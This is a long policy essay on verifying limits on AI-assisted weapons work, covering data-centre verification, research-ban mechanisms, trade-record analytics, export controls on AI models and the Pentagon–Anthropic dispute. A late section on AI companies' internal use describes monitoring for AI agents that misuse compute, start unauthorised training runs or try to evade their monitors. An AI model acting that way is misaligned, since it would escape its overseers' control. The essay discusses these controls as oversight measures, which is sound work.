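In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could verify data-centre rules after a few years of serious effort. They were most hopeful about devices outside the AI chips, such as those on the network cables, which might take as little as several months to design, build and install. New features inside the chips would take several years. Baker and colleagues, writing the same month, outlined a plausible answer to every technical problem they had identified, but expected that states could get around both chip-based and external devices until researchers had made substantial progress.

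The two judgments are compatible, since one is about what an effort could achieve and the other about what exists without it. Both are mainly about whether a declaration is true. Harack and colleagues list checking inference exchanges (requests and answers) among the subjects that need more research. They also suggest studying data centres in shipping containers, which an army could move to secret locations while monitoring continued. This could matter for weapons work, because armies are especially unlikely to reveal where their computers are.

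Besides the power measurements, two companies have since started trials on real hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network recording with re-runs on a rack of H200 chips. It also describes a test site run by Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo gives three examples of claims such systems could prove: that chips are doing only inference, that they are running a particular approved model, and that training follows agreed code and data. The first two claims could be true even while the model was helping to design a missile.

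The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants to go further by building a fully verifiable data centre. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, it proposed a consortium of AI companies, philanthropists and the US government. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would help to lead it. The consortium would combine the separate devices at one site and test whether it could run frontier models at a reasonable cost. Intelligence agencies would try to cheat the site's verification. IFP expects to need a series of pilots, because few of the components have reached the prototype stage and barely 50 people in the world work on the subject.

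Before that, IFP would hold a contest. Each team would get a small cluster of chips and sign mock agreements with the others. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected and for proving that another team had broken one. One of IFP's sample rules restricts content by forbidding inference on gain-of-function virology. The contest may be the most useful part of the proposal for anyone worried about weapons, since it would test a reader against people trying hard to fool it. IFP concedes that the contestants wouldn't be as formidable as a major intelligence service. It also expects AI inspectors to involve "a constant cat-and-mouse game" and would combine them with other methods.

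Even a perfect verifiable data centre would provide no information about chips elsewhere. IFP says its technical methods can work only if each side is confident that the other has no large unreported data centres, and it assigns the job of detecting them to intelligence agencies. Those agencies could easily miss a missile project that needed only a few dozen chips.

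## Checking a ban on research: people, purchases and paper trails

A missile project that needs only a few dozen chips still needs engineers, metal parts and a place to test engines. Monitors who can't find the chips might find one of these instead. The closest existing plan for such a search concerns AI research rather than weapons. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check that nobody is doing a forbidden kind of research.

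Scher led the writing of MIRI's draft treaty, which restricts research as well as computing. He leaves open exactly which research to ban. Checking a ban on research is similar to finding covert weapons work, because inspectors can't count research.

### What makes research easy or hard to detect

Researchers usually have to test a new AI method on chips. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that about half of the advances behind two leading models took less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft treaty would let anyone own chips with twice that much computing power without declaring them, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Researchers who want to improve on the most advanced models therefore need a lot of chips eventually, which makes them easier to detect.

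Weapons research often has a similar bottleneck in physical testing. A model running on a few chips can help design a rocket engine, but engineers have to fire the engine to learn whether it works, so monitors should look for test stands rather than large clusters. The decisive experiment on a virus may be harder to spot because it may need only an ordinary laboratory.

The number of people to monitor also matters. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the researchers relevant to frontier AI, few enough for governments to track. The engineers and biologists who could contribute to some weapon are surely more numerous, and most of them do civilian work. An American national laboratory has tried to track the spread of weapons-relevant expertise by combining nine public data sources totaling about four terabytes. Its paper, *Learning Global Proliferation Expertise Evolution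 using AI-Driven Analytics and Public Information* (2023), calls this task "extremely challenging".

A ban would also discourage people from doing the research. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level once the research became a crime, though he calls the figure speculative. Biological and chemical weapons are already illegal almost everywhere, but missiles mostly aren't, so an engineer who designs one for the government usually commits no crime that a colleague could report.

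Automation could change the checks on a research ban the most. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, but once AI does the research, it would need only chips. AI could also take over weapons design, although people or robots would still have to build the weapons.

### The 28 mechanisms

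Scher lists 28 ways to check a research ban and groups them by target. Five, including public warnings by leaders, make violations less likely but don't detect them. The table's last column is a judgment about how well each group would work against weapons research done with AI.

| Target | Number | Examples | Use against covert weapons research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants, lie detectors, sting operations | Good, but weaker when a project has few staff |
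| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, record-keeping, signed statements | Good at laboratories and companies that accept inspectors |
| Declared chips | 5 | Reading requests to AI models, reviewing training runs, allowing only approved models | Reading requests helps; reviewing training helps little |
| Spread of AI models and methods | 3 | Preventing anyone from building or leaking AI that can do research | Little use once a capable model is public |

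Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective methods against secret projects. For declared organisations, he prefers automated review of their code and their requests to AI models, with a person checking only suspicious findings. These methods would work fairly well for monitoring AI use, since a program that searches requests for banned AI research could also search them for missile design. Scher notes that AI companies already run such programs, so adding a subject would be easy. Proving to outside inspectors that the programs cover everything would be much harder. Inference also needs so few chips that nearly all chips would have to be monitored.

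Another of his preferred measures, reviewing training runs on large clusters, would work badly for missile research. A group might develop a new training method on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to get the full benefit. Most large clusters would be declared, so inspectors who reviewed training runs there could notice an unfamiliar method. A missile group has no such reason to bring its results to a monitored cluster. It might have to borrow a wind tunnel or a test range, but armies own many of these and are unlikely to let inspectors in.

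Signed statements are among the weakest mechanisms. Five or more employees from different parts of an organisation would periodically certify that the organisation was doing no banned research. Scher says this would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. He also doubts that restricting chips to approved models would work, because the nearest precedent, copy protection for digital media, has a poor record. Lie detectors are unreliable too, though the CIA requires its staff to take polygraph tests. Scher thinks even an unreliable test could prompt further investigation, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats a failed test as proof.

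He also suggests testing AI models for unexplained improvements, which could reveal that a developer had broken the ban. Inspectors can test only the models they can access, and they have no equivalent test for a missile in a locked warehouse.

### Whistleblowers in small teams

Scher wants whistleblowers to have anonymous channels, asylum that extends to their families, and financial rewards. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources, including spies and whistleblowers, as feasible within a year. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend adding whistleblower programmes to other methods when a data centre's owner is deliberately hiding it.

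The method depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose each person who understands a project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report in a year is 1 − 0.995^n, where n is the number of people. That is 92% for a project with 500 people, 22% for one with 50, and 2.5% for one with five. Even over ten years, the chance that someone reports the five-person project is only 22%.

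The real rate may be far below 0.5%, at least in a closed society. Biopreparat had dozens of sites, yet it operated for 16 years before its first known defector reached Britain. The rate also depends on people's motives. Scher and colleagues hope that people working secretly on superintelligence would speak up because they feared it, but an engineer on a national missile programme is more likely to believe that the work protects the country.

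AI could replace many of the people who might otherwise expose a secret weapons program. The Yemeni group's copies of Claude at least left a written record with Anthropic. A group that runs a model on its own chips has fewer potential whistleblowers and leaves no such record with an outsider.

### Suppliers and shipments

Even a five-person project has to buy things. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' documents might reveal a hidden data centre. Weapons programmes buy machine tools, valves and measuring instruments, often from abroad.

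Two American nonprofits, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and C4ADS, spent two years testing whether they could find such purchases in public data. Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland (2021), in *Signals in the Noise*, describe the results. They used shipping records that name the sender and the receiver. Searching these records for controlled types of goods proved to be of little use, because customs categories are too broad to separate nuclear equipment from the rest. So they looked at who traded with whom:

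1. They began with companies that governments had already identified as buying for a nuclear programme.
2. They found the foreign suppliers of those companies.
3. They looked for other companies in the same country that bought from the same suppliers.
4. They ranked the new companies, for example by how much of their trade was with those suppliers, and investigated the most suspicious.

In Pakistan, C4ADS started with 55 known companies and organisations and found 3,080 new ones of concern by searching 36,000 shipments. During the research, the US Commerce Department added at least six companies that C4ADS had rated as particularly high risk to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies.

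This took a lot of work, partly because companies' names vary between records, so "Big Technology Electronics Co., Ltd." might also appear as "Big Tech Electric". The team trained a program to recognise a company from its address, goods and trading partners as well as its name. This roughly doubled the number of shipments the program could match to known companies. In one weekly batch of 6,179 shipments, it flagged 46. Analysts checked them in about an hour and rejected two.

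A second program, an *autoencoder*, looked for companies that nobody had listed. An autoencoder learns to compress records and then rebuild them. The team trained it on shipments by companies with no reported link to a weapons programme, so it rebuilt records of ordinary trade accurately and made larger errors on unfamiliar ones. Analysts looked at the shipments with the largest errors. The program produced 50 leads from 4.3 million records, and the Commerce Department later listed at least four of the flagged companies.

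The pilot is good evidence that public trade records can lead to real suspects. It doesn't show what share of suspects the method finds. Four listings from 50 leads is 8%, but the other leads could be innocent companies or guilty ones the government hadn't acted against. Nobody knows how many buyers both programs missed. The autoencoder's "ordinary" records must also have included any secret purchases nobody had noticed, which would have trained it to treat similar purchases as normal.

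Arterburn and colleagues warn that governments might restrict access to trade data or remove details from it, so their suggestion that proliferators may one day find it impossible to evade detection seems too optimistic. OODA Loop, a security news site, reports that censored data and complicated company networks already obscure Chinese trade in military technology, although C4ADS's methods supported more than ten law enforcement actions against Chinese organisations in a year.

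Trade records are most useful against countries that can't make what they need. They would reveal little about a drone maker with domestic suppliers, and nothing about a design an engineer downloaded.

### Export controls based on end use

Once somebody has identified a suspicious buyer, a government needs a legal way to stop the sale. Most export controls apply to listed goods, but the buyer may want something unlisted, such as an ordinary lathe. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, also enforces catch-all controls on unlisted goods. According to BIS's *Part 744 End-Use/End-User Controls*, these can depend on who will use the goods as well as what they will be used for.

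The American rule *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* (eCFR) requires a licence for most destinations if the exporter knows that an item will be used "directly or indirectly" for a nuclear explosive. The rule covers research as well as manufacture. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also tell a company that a particular sale needs a licence. British law, which inherited the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), likewise requires a licence if the government tells an exporter that goods may be intended for nuclear weapons.

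The rule's reach depends on what counts as knowledge. The legal definition, quoted on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, includes awareness of a high probability, and authorities can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts. An exporter who hears that a lathe is going to a secret enrichment plant can't escape the rule by not asking questions. But a seller with no reason for suspicion breaks no rule, so the buyer does best by looking ordinary, as the procurement manager in Moscow tried to do.

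BIS has applied the same approach to AI. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned that companies may need a licence to supply chips for training a model if they know it will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also warned exporters not to "self-blind". The statement deals only with training, so it doesn't address a weapons group that runs a finished model.

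A November 2026 rule also covers running models. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips that the exporter knows are going to a data centre that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies based in those countries. The requirement depends mainly on where the customer is headquartered and the amount of computing, although BIS calls it an end-use control. A small missile project might never use that much computing. The main exception based on purpose is for commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops.

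#### Why the rules fit AI models badly

Export law was designed for goods, blueprints and specialised software. In a 2026 analysis, SIPRI explains that controls on unlisted software usually apply if somebody "specially designed or modified" it for a controlled item. Controls on technical information apply if the information is "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance. A basic learning algorithm has so many uses that it would rarely meet the "required" test, even if a finished weapons model relied on it.

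Export controls generally exempt information and software that are already public, including most open-weight models. Transfers also happen over the internet, where customs officers can't see them, so proving a violation may take a forensic audit of the exporter's computers. SIPRI adds that some researchers may not realise they are exporters.

Training data may be easier to control than algorithms. People select and label data with a purpose in mind, so a collection of labelled radar images would reveal much more about its intended use than the algorithm that learns from it. SIPRI notes that many arms makers prepare their own data, which makes the link to a weapon easier to establish. It recommends that governments specify which end uses should trigger controls, such as fully autonomous weapons, though this would mostly help companies that want to comply.

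A model that runs on a company's own servers poses a different problem. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, in Tech Policy Press, notes that the model stays in the United States and only access to it crosses the border. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company has exported anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply.

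On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. This included foreigners who worked for Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lawfare describes the requirement as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department's stated concern was end use, as officials feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026).

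Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everybody (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive*. The order was a response to a worry about spies, but because it restricted access by nationality, Anthropic's American customers also lost access for over two weeks.

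China, by contrast, proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Until the final list takes effect, companies that sell or license one of these technologies abroad must register the recipient and the intended use. Officials can then compare the stated use with later evidence. But Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report that the controls won't cover technology that is already public, or foreigners who use a restricted model through an app or a programming interface. The controls therefore leave open the two easiest ways for a foreign weapons group to get help from a Chinese model.

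Hosted access is the less worrying of the two exemptions, because a company that runs a model can learn far more about its customers than a seller of lathes can, and so might more often have "knowledge" in the legal sense. It's unclear whether regulators would treat an AI company as blinding itself if it agreed to delete a customer's conversations. If they did, companies would have a strong reason to stop making such agreements.

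### Adding up weak signs

C4ADS's autoencoder picked out a company about 30 minutes' drive from an enrichment plant. Analysts found no trace of it online or in company registries. It had imported lathes, valves and heat exchangers, and the US government later acted against two of its foreign suppliers. Each fact has plausible innocent explanations, but together they seem much more suspicious.

Suppose a country has 100,000 importing companies, and 100 of them are fronts that secretly buy for a weapons programme. There are four warning signs: a location near the plant, no public record, purchases of certain machinery, and a suspicious supplier. Each sign is ten times as common among fronts, appearing in 80% of them and 8% of ordinary companies.

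If the signs are independent, each one multiplies the odds that a company is a front by ten. For a random company, those odds start at 1 to 999. After four signs, they are 10,000 to 999, or about ten to one.

Now suppose the signs share a cause. A new industrial estate has opened near the plant. Its workshops are too new to appear in the registries, and they all bought machinery from the same foreign dealer. They make up a quarter of the ordinary companies near the plant, and each shows all four signs.

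| Signs present | Fronts | Ordinary companies, independent signs | Share that are fronts | Ordinary companies, with the estate | Share that are fronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 80 | 7,992 | 1% | 7,992 | 1% |
| + no public record | 64 | 639 | 9% | 2,478 | 2.5% |
| + machinery | 51 | 51 | 50% | 2,036 | 2.4% |
| + supplier | 41 | 4 | 91% | 2,001 | 2% |

An analyst who assumed the signs were independent would be 91% sure that a company was a front when the chance was only 2%. The third and fourth signs make the search slightly worse, because they rule out some of the fronts and none of the workshops. A more useful sign would be one the estate doesn't explain, such as uranium particles on a company's equipment or questions to an AI model about centrifuges.

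The shared cause can also be in the analysts' heads, as it was when they assumed the worst about Iraq in 2002.

Fronts can also lack these signs for a common reason. If each front had an independent 20% chance of lacking each of the four signs, only about one in 600 would lack all four. But if the same careful organiser set up all 100, he could register them properly, rent offices far from the plant and use new suppliers, and the search would miss every one.

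## Who may look, and how closely: the 1963 test-ban talks and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can search trade records without anyone's permission, but it usually needs permission to look inside a building in another country. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and one of their disagreements was over how often inspectors could visit. The Soviets offered three visits a year, and the Americans asked for seven. Inspectors had to visit because, as Daley explains, an underground explosion could look like an earthquake on a seismograph.

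Both numbers had already changed several times. According to TIME, the United States suggested 20 inspections in 1960. The Soviet Union offered three that year, then withdrew the offer in 1961 and said that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a US State Department account, describes a misunderstanding in late 1962. After two conversations without an interpreter, Soviet officials thought that the American negotiator Arthur Dean would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

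The difference between three and seven inspections matters most if a country plans a series of tests. Suppose seismographs detect 70 unexplained tremors a year, and inspectors choose at random which to visit. If one of the tremors was a secret test, three visits would find it about 4% of the time and seven visits 10%. If ten were secret tests, three visits would find at least one 37% of the time and seven visits 68%. Real inspectors would do better because they would pick the most suspicious tremors. Seismology couldn't determine how high the chance needed to be. Daley calls each side's number a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept.

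In July 1963 Nikita Khrushchev said he would no longer allow any inspections. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspectors, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In August, American officials also began preparing a series of larger underground tests.

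### When no agreement is possible

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a general explanation for failures like this. Inspectors who check one thing usually see others. When they visit a base to confirm that it has no banned missiles, they also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs monitoring that is good enough that cheating isn't worthwhile, but that doesn't reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or build more weapons than to keep the agreement.

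The first requirement can be written as a formula. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, cheating doesn't pay if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the agreement saves the two sides, which is the most the cheater can lose. G is how much better off a successful cheater is than one who gets caught, and k is the cost of the effort.

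Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1 (invented numbers). If the effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, inspectors need at least a 39% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, they need 94%. Suppose also that any inspection with more than a 60% chance of detection would expose too many military secrets. In the first case the states could agree on any level between 39% and 60%, but in the second no level would work. So if AI sped up secret weapons development, it could make an agreement impossible even if inspections were as safe and effective as before.

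Some agreements avoid the problem because they need no inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. The British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because some of its stocks had fallen to "a dangerously low level" and it didn't want other countries to find out.

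The theory also helps explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors after it had suspended its weapons programmes. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who interviewed its staff could have learned how to overthrow him. This was a realistic fear, because the United States was supporting his opponents and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

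States can sometimes redesign an inspection to reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept such visits itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles included more limited inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles.

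The cases fit the theory well, but some have more than one explanation. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites for the success of the SALT talks on missiles, while Vaynman's later work with Volpe gives more weight to the fact that missiles and space rockets had become easier to tell apart. Coe and Vaynman don't discuss the 1963 talks, which fit the theory only partly. Khrushchev described more than three inspections as spying, but a fear of exposing secrets doesn't easily explain why he accepted two or three in December and none in July.

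### What AI changes

Daley applies this argument to a possible agreement under which the United States and China declare all their large training runs. To confirm the size of a run, inspectors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. In doing so, they could also learn which sites do national-security work and how quickly the other country could mobilise its computing in a crisis.

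Better analysis makes it easier to detect violations, but also to learn about a rival's permitted work. A program that can spot an undeclared training run might also work out from routine reports how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images and job advertisements, those reports might reveal when the laboratory's next model will be ready. A state also has to consider what its rival could learn from stored records using the AI systems available five years later.

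Daley expects this to create a feedback loop. A state that fears spying shares less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival then asks for more access, and the fear of spying grows. Domestic opponents of an agreement can make this worse by demanding near-certainty. In the test-ban debates, opponents correctly pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew how practical this would be, so they could assume the worst.

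Daley's warning applies mainly to information that a state has to hand over. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, points out that agreements become easier when states get better at observing each other from outside, because the side being observed gives up nothing extra. An AI system that found hidden data centres in satellite photographs should therefore help, while one that extracted secrets from inspection records would do harm, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

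Checking for weapons work is also harder than Daley's example, because somebody has to read the requests, which may contain secrets the state wants to protect.

#### Would a yes-or-no answer solve the problem?

A reader inside the data centre that reports only whether it found a violation could avoid much of this exposure. Coe and Vaynman say that a third party who revealed nothing except compliance would, in principle, remove the conflict between transparency and security. The missile sensor worked similarly, and both superpowers accepted it.

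A verdict-only reader would largely meet a condition Daley calls *filterability*: the inspected state can check exactly what inspectors collect, keep and pass on. It would therefore weaken his feedback loop, at least at declared sites. However, four problems remain:

- **Location.** The other side has to know where the data centre is. That is harmless for a commercial site, but it could provide a target if the site were military.
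- **The question itself.** An answer to "Is this site designing submarines?" may be a military secret even if it is one word long.
- **False alarms.** Coe and Vaynman's basic model has none. They note that a high rate would make agreements harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even if it complied. An AI reader will certainly make some mistakes.
- **What happens after a "yes".** The accused state must either reveal more or leave its rival to act on a single word. Daley points out that cryptography can't decide who should judge ambiguous evidence, or how much risk a government should accept.

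The third party also has to be trustworthy, and Saddam apparently didn't think the UN's inspectors in Iraq were. An AI reader can't secretly work for the CIA the way a person can, but somebody has to build it, and each state would suspect the other of tampering with it.

### A supplier and its own government

The American military's use of Claude raised a related question within one country about how much control a company should have over what its government does with an AI model. This account relies mainly on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed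 to drop most of them but kept the bans on those two uses.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't anticipate. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's main argument was that a company shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael claimed in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two limits. The government's lawyer told an appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

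The objection to a veto is serious, even for people who agree with Anthropic's two limits. Voters can't remove the head of a software company as they can a government that fights badly or cruelly. An army also can't plan around a tool if the supplier might object to the operation. Thayer (2026) makes the second point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank.

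On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use an emergency law to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

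#### Two rulings

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that the designation had no reasonable basis. Anthropic can't change Claude or shut it down once it is installed on military systems, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The Pentagon was still negotiating the day after it signed the designation, when Michael wrote to Anthropic that "we are very close here". The court added that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

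On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that Hegseth had acted within the law and the Constitution because weighing the risks of new technology was his responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, the same two judges had stressed how unpredictable AI models are. One of them, Neomi Rao, called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

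The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand, but the judges disagreed about how far to defer to the Pentagon. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it.

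#### What Anthropic could see

Although the dispute was about control, Anthropic had almost no way to check how the Pentagon used Claude. It couldn't see the Pentagon's requests or the risk score that the military version gave each one, and the scoring system couldn't block anything. The California court described the two limits as purely contractual. If an officer had used Claude to build a fully autonomous weapon, the investigators who found the Yemeni rocket project couldn't have read the requests.

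Monitoring by AI companies is weakest for governments, which develop most of the world's weapons. Most of this work is legal and known to the customer's own government. But a rival state seeking assurance about it could get little from the AI company. Given how strongly the Pentagon reacted to two written promises, it would probably have resisted even harder if Anthropic had asked to read its requests.

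OpenAI did negotiate some access in its deal with the Pentagon. One of its researchers gives a personal view of the deal in a blog post, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. The contract rules out using OpenAI's models for domestic mass surveillance or to direct lethal autonomous weapons. It also lets OpenAI run its own safeguards and place engineers on site. The deal didn't initially cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, which do the most sensitive work.

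This suggests that the Pentagon will accept some supervision by a supplier, at least if it can describe the arrangement as lawful use. The researcher thinks it is too soon to know whether the safeguards will work, and warns that abuse is much harder to detect in classified settings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the reported safety arrangements "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. Engineers with security clearances could see much more than Anthropic could, but they would usually be forbidden to tell the public what they saw.

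### AI companies' own use

When an AI company uses its own models, no outside provider sees the requests. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies monitor themselves. It recommends that they be able to detect their own AI agents "egregiously misusing compute", for instance by starting unauthorised training runs or researching weapons of mass destruction. Researchers in both China and the West co-wrote the paper, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries.

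Companies should have these tools by the time AI agents do most of their research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define that point as when losing its AI agents would hurt a company's productivity more than dismissing half of its engineers and researchers. The tools could include limits on the computing available to each experiment and a plan for restricting or shutting down an agent that behaves suspiciously. They should also work against an agent that is trying to evade them.

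The proposal addresses rogue employees and AI agents with goals of their own. It would be much less useful if the company's managers had approved the weapons work, perhaps for a government, because the monitoring would then record an authorised project. The monitoring might also miss a small project, since Clymer and colleagues focus on large amounts of computing.

Outsiders have little chance of noticing either. When Clymer and colleagues wrote, government testing institutes in Britain and the United States assessed models only before release and could not track how companies used them internally. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments could test internal models continuously and interview technical staff. Both would help, but tests measure what a model can do rather than what it has done, and staff may not know what thousands of agents are working on.

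### Searching for weapons and searching for dissent

A system that can read everyone's AI requests to find weapons projects can also find critics of the government. The hard part is getting access to the text, training a model to read it and linking requests to people. After that, somebody could change what the system searches for by rewriting a few lines of instructions.

The need for people has always limited this kind of surveillance. The OpenAI researcher notes that about 1% of East Germany's population served as informants, on top of the secret police's full-time staff. A state has to recruit and pay informants, and some refuse or talk. AI systems reading the conversations wouldn't leak anything or disobey an illegal order. If 300 million people each exchanged 10,000 tokens a day with AI systems, the daily total would be 3 trillion tokens. One data centre with 100,000 chips could process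 that in about four hours at the speed Cankaya and colleagues assume for a site of that size, 200 million tokens a second.

The people who run such a system would also have a good excuse for secrecy. If they published exactly what triggers an alarm, weapons designers could avoid it, but if they didn't, the public couldn't tell whether the system also searched for the names of opposition politicians. Even a system run honestly could do harm, because people who think the government may be reading their questions might stop asking about strikes, abortion or how to leave the country. A government can also arrest people, whereas an AI company can only close their accounts.

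One reply is that AI companies already read requests to find misuse, so the danger exists with or without an agreement on weapons. That is true, but it also means a government wouldn't need to build much. Another reply is that an engineered pandemic could kill millions, and most people would accept some loss of privacy to prevent one. This is a much better argument for searching requests about dangerous viruses than for searching everything.

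Several safeguards could reduce the danger, some from proposals for checking data centres and others from Daley and the OpenAI contract. The warrant is a familiar protection for private papers.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of subjects, which nobody can change alone | Quietly adding political topics | Depends on who has to approve changes |
| Text stays with the provider unless the reader flags it | An official archive of everybody's conversations | Each false alarm exposes an innocent person |
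| A warrant before officials learn who the user is | Fishing for names | Judges often defer to claims of national security |
| Short storage periods | Searching old conversations for new offences | Investigators may miss projects that last for months |
| Logs that outsiders can audit | Hidden misuse | The government can classify the logs |

The first safeguard should work better between rival states than inside one country. If the United States and China both have to approve any change to the search, each has a strong reason to refuse the other's additions. Inside one country, the second approval might come from another part of the same government. It would be better for it to come from a court or an independent regulator, though these are not truly independent in every country. This safeguard would probably be weakest in the countries where political surveillance is most likely.

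Keeping the list short is the simplest way to protect dissent. A search limited to nerve agents and dangerous pathogens would pick up few political conversations, and an auditor could test it fairly easily. But it would have missed the rocket in Yemen and the drones with a target in Donetsk. To catch those, the list would have to include guidance software, explosives and drones, which students, hobbyists and journalists covering a war also ask about.
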